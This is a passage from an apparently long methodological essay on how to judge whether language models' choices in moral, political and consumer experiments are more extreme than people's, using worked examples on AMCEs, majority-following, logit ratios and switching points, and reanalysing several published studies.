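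| Republican man v Democratic man | 3–2 | Republican man |
| Democratic man v Republican woman | 0–5 | Republican woman |
| Democratic man v Democratic woman | 3–2 | Democratic man |
| Republican woman v Democratic woman | 3–2 | Republican woman |

The two men win 14 of the 30 votes cast in their contests, and the two women win 16 of 30. The AMCE of being a man is 14/30 − 16/30, or −1/15, although most voters prefer a man.

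The sign flips because the AMCE mixes the direction of a preference with its intensity. Voters 1 to 3 care mainly about party and rank the men only one place higher on average. Voters 4 and 5 care mainly about gender and rank the women two places higher. Added up across voters, the women's advantage is four places and the men's is three.

Bansak and colleagues accept the arithmetic but defend the AMCE. Voters almost never face two candidates who differ in only one respect, so the strength of their preferences affects how they vote. The AMCE gives the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the pattern of voters' preferences. In this example, a man drawn at random gets a smaller share than a woman, 46.7% against 53.3%. Imai concludes that both sides are right about the mathematics. They disagree about which quantity is more useful, and he thinks that depends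 on the application.

Whether a language model looks more extreme than the people it imitates can depend entirely on which quantity is measured. A model that follows the majority would pick the winner of each contest, so men would win four of their six appearances and women two of six. Its AMCE is +1/3, which is opposite in sign to the human figure and five times as large in magnitude. Yet it makes the same choice as Voters 1, 2 and 3 in all six contests, so it is exactly as extreme as most of the electorate.

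Matching the human AMCE and following the human majority are therefore different goals. In this example, no deterministic agent can match the human AMCE, because its own AMCE can only be 0, ±1/3 or ±2/3. An agent with an AMCE of −1/15 would have to vary its answers and would sometimes vote against the majority.

Some researchers instead report marginal means, the average share of choices that options with a given feature receive. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows advice to use them when comparing groups. Marginal means would not remove the conflict here, because the marginal mean for men is 46.7% among the voters and 66.7% for the majority-follower.

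### Checking against the majority, item by item

Researchers can account for majority-following by building the human benchmark from majority choices. They take the option most people chose in each pair and treat the full set of choices as one respondent's answers. They then apply the same estimator to that respondent and to the model. In the election example, the benchmark becomes +1/3, so a model with an AMCE of +1/3 no longer looks unusual.

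The model's choices also have to match the majority's on individual pairs, because very different choices can produce the same AMCE. A voter who always puts Democrats first, and prefers men within each party, also has an AMCE of +1/3 for men but disagrees with the majority in four of the six contests.

This check needs several human answers to the same pair, which most conjoint experiments don't provide. Eight yes/no attributes make 256 possible profiles and 32,640 different pairs, so hardly any pair comes up twice in an ordinary sample. Hung and colleagues gave each simulated respondent the same pairs that a real respondent had seen, but one human answer per pair isn't enough to establish a majority. A researcher would have to use a small fixed set of pairs or estimate the majorities with a statistical model.

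Close majorities are also easy to get wrong. If 52% of a population prefers A, a sample of 100 people will show a majority for B about 31% of the time. A model that follows the true majority would then appear to depart from it.

A model can agree with the majority on every question and still have extreme preferences. For example, a model that would give up almost anything for a balcony sides with the majority as long as none of the questions involve giving up much for one.

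### Checking against individual people

The researcher can instead compare the model with each person separately. In the election example, the effect of being a man is +1/3 for three voters and −2/3 for the other two. The average effect is −1/15, which no voter has. A model with an effect of +1/3 matches the median voter, and two voters have stronger preferences than it does, in the opposite direction.

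Zhirkov's *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* proposes a way to estimate such effects for real respondents. Researchers more often compare subgroups, such as men and women or left and right, but subgroup averages still hide the disagreement within each group. Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten's *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* argues that many questions in the AMCE dispute need individual data, and tests how well individual effects predict.

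Few experiments ask each person enough questions to tell stronger preferences from more consistent choices. With six pairs of options, a yes/no attribute differs in about three. Someone who ignores the attribute has a one in four chance of choosing the same way all three times, and would then look as consistent as a deterministic model. With enough respondents like this, an extreme model would look ordinary.

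Human error makes a person's preferences look weaker than they are. At the error rate of about 13% that Clayton and colleagues estimated, someone who always prefers a balcony chooses the flat with one 87% of the time when the flats are otherwise identical. That person's effect is 0.74, while a noiseless model with the same taste has an effect of 1. Comparing the model with individuals therefore removes disagreement between people from the benchmark, but not each person's inconsistency.

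### Ratios of logit weights

Dividing one logit coefficient by another removes λ, because it multiplies both:

λ*w*<sub>1</sub> / λ*w*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub> / *w*<sub>2</sub>.

In the table of flats, the coefficient for a balcony is about twice the coefficient for parking for both people and Model 1, and about four times as large for Model 2. Model 1 therefore differs from people only in being more consistent, while Model 2 puts more weight on a balcony relative to parking. Because we compare ratios, we no longer have to assume that either attribute matters equally to both groups. Ratios of AMCEs don't separate preferences from consistency in this way, because noise changes them even when preferences stay the same.

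If one of the attributes is a price, the ratio gives willingness to pay. Jin and colleagues calculated it for travel in Beijing by dividing the coefficients for features such as travel time by the coefficient for cost. People's estimated willingness to pay was slightly higher when "car" or "bus" headed a column than when it appeared in a row among the other attributes. If a model and people saw the question in different formats, that could also cause a gap between their estimates.

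Ratios are also imprecise when the coefficient in the denominator is small. With 100 answers, the human parking coefficient of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.89. Even if we knew the balcony coefficient exactly, the ratio of balcony to parking could be anywhere between about 1 and 12.

Disagreement within the population causes a different problem. Suppose half the population cares only about balconies and the other half only about parking. A single logit fitted to everyone gives the two attributes equal coefficients, so their ratio is 1, though nobody would trade them one for one. A model that chooses only by balcony would look extreme, although half the population chooses the same way. The ratio also can't be computed for a noiseless agent, because a logit fitted to its choices has no finite coefficients.

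### The point at which the agent switches

A researcher can measure an exchange rate even for an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The researcher steadily increases what the agent gives up by choosing its preferred option, and records when it switches. For example, suppose a self-driving car can save either one child or a group of adults. The researcher starts with one adult and adds more until the car saves the adults.

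Suppose 100 people answer, each with a fixed switching point. Twenty save the adult even when the choice is between one child and one adult. Another 20 switch at two adults, 25 at three, 15 at five and 10 at ten, while the last 10 always save the child. The median person switches at three. The table compares these people with two deterministic models and a third that gives one child almost as much weight as ten adults but chooses very inconsistently (a logit rule with λ = 0.1).

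| Adults against one child | People who save the child | Firm model, switches at 3 | Firm model, switches at 10 | Wavering model, switches at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 3 | 35% | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 49% |

A study that only compared one child with one adult would misrepresent all three models. The two firm models would look identical and more extreme than people, and the wavering model would look milder than people. But the model that switches at three adults has the median person's preference, even though it holds that preference firmly. The other two are extreme because they would let five adults die to save one child, which 80 of the 100 people would not do.

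A wavering agent's switching point is where it chooses each option half the time. Under the logit rule, the two options have equal scores at this point, and λ does not affect where it falls. A less consistent agent's choices change more gradually around this point, so the researcher needs more answers to locate it.

Following the majority doesn't change the exchange rate either. A model that follows the majority saves the child as long as more than half of people would, so it switches at three adults, where the median person does. This holds whenever each person switches only once as the number of adults rises. If a model switches at ten adults, following the majority on every question can't explain it.

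The same method works for trivial preferences. Suppose an agent always picks the right-handed candidate when two candidates are otherwise equal. If it would switch to the left-handed candidate when that candidate had slightly more experience, its exchange rate would be close to zero.

The gaps between questions limit how precisely the switching point can be measured. In the table, an agent that switches between five and ten adults could have its true limit at six or at nine. The median can also be a poor summary of a divided population. If 51 people would switch at one adult and 49 would never switch, the median is one, but if two of the 51 changed their minds, the majority would never switch. The researcher should therefore report both the median and the number of people who switch later than the model or never switch. For the firm model that switches at ten, that number is 10, all of whom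 never switch.

An exchange rate between children and adults may not carry over to other trade-offs, such as those involving money or a risk of injury. Some agents may also have no single switching point. A model might save the child over two adults, abandon it for three and save it again over five, perhaps because the wording changed. A researcher who raises the number only until the first switch would miss this, so it is safer to ask every question in the series, in random order. If a model still saves the child at the highest number, the researcher has only a lower limit on its exchange rate. The model may follow a rule that no number of adults would override, or it may switch at a slightly higher number than the researcher tested.

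## Moral, political and consumer choice experiments

Most of the experiments in which language models looked more extreme than people recorded how often a model chose each option and compared that with a human average. Few measured a switching point. The published figures are still often enough to calculate how much of the gap an agent could produce by always choosing the option most people chose.

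### Self-driving cars

Takemoto's 2023 version of the Moral Machine experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced. The models ran at their default settings and had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 gave one of these answers in about 95% of 10,000 dilemmas, and Llama 2 in about 80% of 50,000. Takemoto suggested that the models' effects might be larger than the worldwide human averages because training rewards confident predictions, or because the training text gives too much weight to Western values.

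*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models, again at default settings. The table gives some of its average marginal component effects (AMCEs), on the scale that runs to 1. A negative figure means the model favours the other group.

| Who is spared | People | Model | Model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | GPT-4 | above 0.9 |
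| Larger groups over smaller ones | 0.6 | GPT-4 | above 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | GPT-4 | 0.4 |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.4 | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | GPT-4o | 0.2 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | Claude 3 Opus | about −0.5 |
| High status over low status | 0.3 | Claude 3 Opus | −0.3 |

A human effect of 0.6 means that about 80% of choices spared the humans. An agent that follows the majority would spare them nearly every time, so GPT-4 could get its score without a stronger preference than people have. The same is true of sparing women over men, where the human effect of 0.1 means a split of about 55/45. GPT-4's 0.4 is well below what an agent could reach by following that narrow majority. Neither study makes this calculation.

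Other rows are harder to explain this way. People's choices depend more on age than on obeying the law, whereas GPT-4o's depend far more on the law. An agent with people's tastes that made fewer mistakes should still give age more weight. Ahmad and Takemoto also found that two early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and that the next version favoured pedestrians by 0.7. These preferences are opposite, so at least one version's preference differed from the human majority's.

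GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and every Gemini model tended to spare less fit people, the opposite of what humans tend to do. A majority-follower would do this only if most people slightly preferred to save the less fit and a minority cared much more about saving the fit, as in the example of the pet-friendly flats. We can't rule that out from averages alone, but it seems unlikely. Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models may be protecting people they treat as vulnerable.

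### Labels that look like preferences

Some of the reversals may come from how the options were labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's code and found that it distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels. When a dilemma compared fit people with less fit people, Case 2 was the option that spared the less fit about 74% of the time. An agent that always answered "Case 2" would therefore have an AMCE of about −0.49 for fitness, even if it had no preference between fit and less fit people.

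By the same counts, this agent would appear to favour humans over pets, women over men, low status over high status and smaller groups over larger ones. PaLM 2 showed all of these tendencies in the 2023 study, plus a mild preference for sparing the less fit. When Takemoto asked why it had sacrificed the larger group, the response was often "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." Oh and Demberg did not test PaLM 2, so a bias towards one label is only a conjecture. Claude 3 Opus also fits the pattern, at least on species, gender, fitness and status.

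Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and tested six models and two variants of a seventh, at a temperature of 0.6. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 more often than Case 1 (59% to 33%, with the remaining answers invalid). But many of its preferences now differed substantially from those in the original study, and it was unclear whether it had any preference about fitness.

They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, using about 1,000 pairs of prompts per attribute that differed only in this order. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice of whom to spare in 4% of the pairs that set humans against pets, 16% of those that varied the size of the group, and 76% of those that set men against women. Its choices on gender therefore depended mostly on the order of the outcomes. A model like this can respond very consistently to a repeated prompt without having a consistent preference between men and women.

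Ahmad and Takemoto followed the 2023 method and mention no balancing, so the reversals in their results are uncertain. The larger effects are also uncertain, because a tendency to choose Case 2 would inflate the preference for women and for humans over pets.

### One number for nine preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested whether larger models' moral judgments are closer to people's. The study covers 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, all at default settings. Takemoto measured the Euclidean distance between each model's AMCEs and the human AMCEs across nine attributes. This distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, and it was smaller for models that reason at length before answering than for others of similar size.

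The distance is a poor measure of extremity because it ignores direction. If the human effect is 0.2, models at 0.6 and −0.2 are equally far away, although the first exaggerates the human preference and the second reverses it. The distance can also be larger for an agent that agrees with the majority than for one that chooses at random. Suppose an agent follows the majority so firmly that its effect is 1 on all six main attributes, and it matches people exactly on the other three. With the human figures from Ahmad and Takemoto, its distance is about 1.6. The distance for an agent that tosses a coin for every dilemma is between 1.1 and 1.2, so it would count as better aligned.

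Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) had this problem with a similar measure in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. They gave models 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, randomised which outcome came first, and set the temperature to zero. Three small models had effects close to zero on every attribute, yet they scored closer to people than Llama 3 70B did. Vida and colleagues describe these three as deciding at random. The models are unlikely to have literally done so at a temperature of zero, and because the order was randomised, a model that always picked the same position would produce the same result.

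Their study also shows that deterministic models don't always look more extreme. The mean absolute AMCE was 0.27 for people, 0.26 for Llama 3 70B and 0.15 or less for the other models. Llama 3 70B's preferences were about as strong as people's, but often went in the opposite direction. It favoured pets over humans, smaller groups over larger ones and low status over high status.

Ahmad and Takemoto found that the same model preferred to save humans. Their prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", whereas Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose a scenario. Perhaps Llama 3 answered with the group it wanted to save, but the researchers interpreted its answer as the outcome it chose. That would make ordinary preferences appear reversed, though neither study tested this explanation.

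### Inaction and answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used more realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 responded to the same 22 dilemmas and had to give advice or answer as a person would.

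In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. Unlike people, they were also biased towards answering "no". A model with this bias may answer "no" to both "Should I report my boss?" and "Should I keep quiet about my boss?"

The models' preference for inaction in this first study could come from following the majority. Suppose 60% of people would do nothing in nine of the 13 dilemmas, and 40% would do nothing in the other four. People then choose inaction 54% of the time on average, but an agent that always follows the majority chooses it in nine dilemmas, or 69% of the time. The agent looks biased towards inaction even though it agrees with most people in every dilemma. The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, and following the majority could explain some of that too if most people usually chose the altruistic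 option.

We could separate the two explanations by looking only at dilemmas in which most people would act. A model that follows the majority always acts in these, while one with a real bias towards inaction sometimes does not.

The yes–no bias is different because most people give the same practical answer to both versions of a question, so an agent that sides with the majority should do the same. If a dilemma splits people almost evenly, though, a slight effect of wording can change the majority's answer, and the agent will switch completely. But people have no general lean towards "no", so these switches would go in both directions and roughly cancel out.

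Two further studies suggest that the bias towards inaction is also partly real. In one, researchers recruited 474 new participants and rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people's answers stayed relatively stable while the models kept both biases. The other study used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and people showed neither bias. If rewording an option as inaction doesn't make most people choose it, following the majority can't explain why the rewording makes a model choose it.

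Cheung and colleagues also tested three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that the biases come from post-training.

### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which patient in each of 14 pairs should get the only available kidney. The pairs came from an earlier experiment with people, and the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered the whole set 60 times at a temperature of 1.

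Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. The figure for eight models ranged from 0.24% (two of 840 answers) for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the models, the majority seems to be each model's own usual answer, because Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people did not.

These figures compare the disagreement among many people with the inconsistency of one model. A person who sided with the majority on all 14 pairs would score 0%, below every model in the study, but nobody would call that person extreme. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the comparison unfair, but argue that the spread of a model's answers matters in practice because a hospital would query a single system many times.

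In another version, respondents could choose to flip a coin. People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the pairs of patients, but the models hardly ever did. Dickerson and colleagues tried four other wordings, including "I need more information", with little effect on most models. They interpret the result as a bias towards firm answers, but an agent that always gives the most common human answer would behave the same way. If 20% of people choose the coin and 50% choose Patient A, that agent picks Patient A every time. A better test would use two nearly identical patients, because most people might then prefer the coin.

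Other findings from the study are harder to explain away. In another experiment, 289 people and each model, run 30 times, compared eight types of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people as a group could still favour an older patient when the younger one drank frequently and was in remission.

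This is a rough version of the switching-point test. When the researchers made the younger patient worse in two respects, people's preference changed but DeepSeek's did not. This is some of the best evidence among these experiments that a model gives one attribute more weight than people do, although two steps are too few to show how much more.

The models also went against the majority on several pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be controversial. The models put more weight on the years of life a patient would gain, while people put more on waiting time. A model that simply followed the majority would not disagree with it, but a model can disagree without having extreme preferences. If 63% of people choose Patient A, a deterministic model whose tastes differ only slightly from the typical person's may choose Patient B every time. The model's rate of choosing Patient A is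 then 63 percentage points below the population's, even though 37% of people agree with the model.

Smaller models did not track the majority closely. Dickerson and colleagues had four of them predict 1,320 individual choices between kidney patients, and the models were right only 54–58% of the time. After training on 3,960 other choices by the same people, they were right 69–77% of the time. A decision tree, a simple statistical model, reached 78% when fitted to the same training choices. Much of the original gap therefore came from the models having the wrong priorities.

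### Shopping agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent opened two product pages and had to add the "best" product to its basket. The two products came from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and customer ratings within ten percentage points. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers added a nudge to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, except for OpenAI's reasoning models, which ran at 1. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each among the same products.

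The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. Cherep and colleagues also ran the models on pairs with equal ratings, and on pairs with equal ratings and prices, but did not give these pairs to people.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal | Nudge | Nudge, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |
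| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people, or more. These multiples are unreliable because the human effects are so small. Among the human effects, only that of nudges was statistically significant, so the data don't establish that people preferred higher ratings. If the effect of a lower price is really 9.4 points, people picked the cheaper product about 55% of the time. An agent that always made the majority's choice could show an effect close to 100 points.

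o3's price effect jumped from 15.2 to 83.3 points, as we would expect from an agent that looks at ratings first and considers price only when ratings are equal. Cherep and colleagues describe this as a hierarchical rule. The noiseless agent in the example of the two flats behaved in the same way, and it had the same tastes as the people around it. o3's response to nudges also grew as the researchers removed the other differences. An agent that is nearly indifferent to the words "best seller" may still let them decide between two products that are otherwise equal.

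On the original pairs, nudges had less effect on nine of the 17 models than on people, and more on the other eight, up to 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. People picked the nudged product only about 55% of the time, so a model that always made the majority's choice could show even the largest of these effects. Most models responded even more strongly when the two products had equal ratings and prices, but there is no human figure for those pairs, and people might also rely on a recommendation in that case.

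The effect of the order in which agents saw the products is much harder to explain by majority-following. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 88.8 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35.4, while people leaned towards the first by a statistically insignificant 4 points. An agent that followed the majority might exaggerate that lean if nothing else distinguished the products, but this would not explain why the two models favoured opposite positions. Price and ratings also had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, though they seem to matter to people at least as much as order.

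The experiment's 1,500 human choices, about 30 for each pair of products, could show whether the agents agree with the clearer human majorities. But only a third of these choices were made without a nudge, and about ten per pair are too few to identify a narrow majority.

The study doesn't measure how much more an agent would pay for a better rating. The researchers tested larger gaps in price and in rating, but kept the other attribute roughly constant each time. The agents responded to small gaps almost as strongly as to large ones, which is typical of an agent that checks which product is cheaper but gives little weight to how much cheaper it is.

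### Ratings of people in short descriptions

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on rating scales, whereas the earlier experiments forced a choice between two options. It used four factorial surveys, in which respondents rate short descriptions of people whose attributes vary at random. In one survey, respondents said how likely they would be to hire an applicant. In another, they imagined being a landlord and said how likely they would be to invite someone to a viewing. About 500 people took part in each survey, and each person rated eight descriptions. Eleven open models rated every description 200 times with the scale in its usual order and 200 times with the labels reversed.

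Some effects were larger in the models than in people. A college degree raised Llama 8B's hiring rating by 0.79 points on a five-point scale, and registration as a Republican lowered Qwen 8B's by 0.44. But in a survey about fair wages, the effects were closer to zero in every model than in people.

On a rating scale, an agent that always gives the most common human rating can show either no effect or an exaggerated one. Suppose most landlords give an applicant a 4, and changing the applicant's occupation lowers the average rating by 0.2. If 4 is still the most common rating, the agent shows no effect. If the most common rating falls to 3, the agent's rating drops by a full point, five times the human effect. The size of a model's effect is therefore weak evidence about whether its preference is stronger than people's, unless the researchers also report the distribution of human ratings.

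In the landlord survey, for example, the effects for instruction-tuned Qwen 14B all rounded to 0.00, yet several were statistically significant. With hundreds of nearly identical ratings per description, a difference of less than a hundredth of a point can pass a significance test.

Some effects also had opposite signs in people and models. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who are not trans, while the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 70B rated them 0.15 and 0.05 points higher. The base version of Llama 70B was close to people, at −0.18. Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in post-training. In support of this, the same models still showed stereotypes about marginalised groups in multiple-choice questions and free writing. The difference between models and people in these surveys therefore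 seems real, but it isn't an exaggeration of people's views.

### Models beside individual voters

Averaging can also make people's political views look milder than they are. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Large Language Models Are Often Politically Extreme, Usually Ideologically Inconsistent, and Persuasive Even in Informational Contexts*, which compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and a representative sample of voters. The models' small overall lean towards one party was the net result of extreme views on particular topics that offset each other, as they do in many moderate voters.

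Following the majority could produce this pattern. If voters split 60/40 on ten issues, with the left-wing position ahead on five and the right-wing position ahead on the other five, the average position is mild on every issue. A majority-follower takes a definite side on all ten but has no overall lean, and the same is true of any voter who holds the ten popular views. Following the majority could not produce a position that most voters reject. To call a model extreme on an issue, a researcher would have to show that few individual voters go as far as it does.

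Only the kidney study compares models with the human majority on each question. For the other experiments, the last column of the table is an inference from the published figures.

| Study | Human benchmark | What survives the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Takemoto, four models | Worldwide average effects | Little. Following the majority could produce the larger effects, and uneven labels could produce the reversals. |
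| Ahmad and Takemoto, 52 models | Worldwide average effects | Different priorities, such as law ahead of age, if they hold up with balanced labels |
| Takemoto, 75 configurations | Distance from worldwide average effects | Nothing about extremity, because the distance ignores direction |
| Vida and colleagues | Worldwide average effects | Reversed preferences in Llama 3 70B, unless it misread the prompt. Effects were no larger than people's on average. |
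| Cheung and colleagues | Average answers, and people's stability when the wording changes | The yes–no bias, and at least part of the bias towards inaction |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Share of people choosing each patient | Different priorities, and DeepSeek's refusal to trade youth for health and sobriety. The lack of indecision does not survive. |
| Cherep and colleagues | Average effects among 30 people | Large effects of the order in which agents saw the products |
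| Weeber and colleagues | Average effects among about 500 people per survey | More favourable ratings of some marginalised groups |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Individual voters, legislators and judges | Any position that few individual voters share |

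## Simulated replications of social science experiments

In the choice experiments, researchers compared a model's choices with a human average. In other studies, they use the model to simulate a whole sample of participants. They describe an invented respondent to the model, give it the text a real participant would have read, and record its answer. They repeat this for many respondents and then calculate the treatment effect, which is the difference in average answers between respondents who received a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and those who did not.

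### Effects of the wrong size

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have been repeating results from that data. But the predictions were systematically too large, at around twice the real effects according to a commentary on the study by the economist Bickley.

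A correlation can't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Halving GPT-4's predictions would fix the problem if it always exaggerated by a factor of two, but if the factor varies, halving only works on average. For example, if GPT-4 predicts ten points for each of two messages whose real effects are three and seven points, halving gives five for both. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the two probably make somewhat different mistakes.

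Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects. An earlier version, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, covers 154 experiments and only GPT-4, which reproduced 76.0% of 618 main effects and 47.0% of 138 interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect. If GPT-4 responded exactly as people do and the samples were the same size, that figure would be about 83%. Most of GPT-4's effects were above the original study's 95% confidence interval.

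GPT-4 may exaggerate even more than this comparison implies, because journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published effects tend to be too large. In one experiment, people read a passage that called them either "consumers" or "individuals", then said how much they trusted others to save water. The original study found a Cohen's *d* (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.87. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology studies with much larger samples, found 0.12.

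*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) also reproduced interactions less often than main effects, with 6 of 22 interactions (27%) compared to 84 of 111 main effects (76%). With so few interactions tested, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 13% to 48%. The paper notes that interactions are also hard to replicate with human participants, partly because detecting them requires larger samples. But researchers can run a model as often as they like, so sample size can't fully explain the low rate unless they kept the simulated samples small.

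Majority-following could be another reason. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 45% to 55% among young people and from 45% to 49% among older people, a human interaction of six points. An agent that follows the majority in each group switches from opposing the policy to supporting it when imitating young people, but opposes it throughout when imitating older people, so its interaction is 100 points. If support had started at 55% in both groups, the agent would have supported the policy throughout and shown no interaction.

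### The "correct answer" effect

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2 with GPT-3.5. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1.0 and expected the answers to vary. In the six studies they could not analyse, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model seemed to answer questions of opinion as if they had a right answer.

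They then reversed the order of the answer options. The table shows six of the nine questions with near-uniform answers.

| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kiss from a film star or $50, both certain? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| The same choice, with a 1% chance of getting either? | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| May someone push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% yes | 0% yes | under 1% yes |
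| Sign a release to appear in a supermarket's commercial? | 54% sign | over 99% sign | 92% sign |
| Go to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item? | 49% go | 100% go | 100% go |
| Go to a distant shop for a discount on an expensive item? | 32% go | 100% go | over 99% go |

GPT-3.5 was close to deterministic on these questions, but its usual answer matched the most common human answer on only four of the nine. When asked about political orientation, it chose the last option on the list, "strongly conservative", in 99.6% of runs. With the options reversed, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3% of runs.

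The two shopping questions come from an experiment on framing. Shoppers save the same amount either way, but more people travel when the saving is on the cheap item. In Many Labs 2 the difference was 17 percentage points. GPT-3.5 always travelled, so its effect was zero. An agent that followed the majority would have stayed at the nearer shop both times, so its effect would also have been zero. In the film star experiment, GPT-3.5 chose the kiss each time, but an agent that followed the majority would have switched from the kiss to the cash as the odds fell. That agent's effect would have been 100 points, compared with four for people.

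Park and colleagues prompted the model to answer the trolley question as people with random combinations of age, race, religion and education, but all 982 runs still said that pushing the man was wrong.

Later models reproduce more results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms run their production and services. The smallest Qwen model replicated three of the nine, and the largest replicated seven. Nearly all the models failed to replicate at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting times affect purchases. In *LLMs in the Lab*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity got the direction of the effects right in a mathematics task and a social judgment task. Gemini consistently overestimated the effects' size, and Perplexity came closest to the human data.

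Replication has improved, but the mostly newer models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested still tended to repeat answers and varied less than people do.

### Inflated differences and narrow spread

A standardised effect such as Cohen's *d* can go wrong in the difference or in the spread, and the ratio of the model's *d* to the human *d* is the product of the two errors:

(model's difference ÷ human difference) × (human standard deviation ÷ model's standard deviation).

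In the earlier example, an argument raises people's rating of a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20.

| | Difference in averages | Standard deviation | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Model that reacts too strongly | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Model that varies too little | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Model that reacts too weakly and hardly varies | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

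The second and third rows have the same *d*, but a campaign could trust only the third row's model to predict how many points its argument would gain. Halving that model's prediction would make it less accurate. The last model has the largest *d*, but it underestimates the argument's effect.

The results from GPT-3.5 contain both errors. They also show how little a count of successful replications reveals about size.

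| Experiment | *d* in Many Labs 2 | *d* for GPT-3.5 | Did GPT-3.5 replicate Many Labs 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being called "consumers" lowers trust | 0.12 | 0.11 | No |
| People think others would choose as they do (traffic fine) | 0.95 | 1.27 | Yes |
| An expensive scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat | 0.78 | 9.25 | Yes |
| Unprepared students expect the teacher to call on them | 0.18 | −2.49 | No |

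The first experiment counts as a failure because GPT-3.5's confidence interval, −0.01 to 0.23, just included zero. The third counts as a success even though its effect was twelve times too large. The ratings' narrow spread must account for part of that. If the ratings were on a seven-point scale, the two averages could differ by at most six points, and a *d* of 9.25 would need a standard deviation of no more than about 0.65. In the last experiment, the effect had the wrong sign, so the averages themselves must be wrong, because dividing by a small standard deviation can't change an effect's sign.

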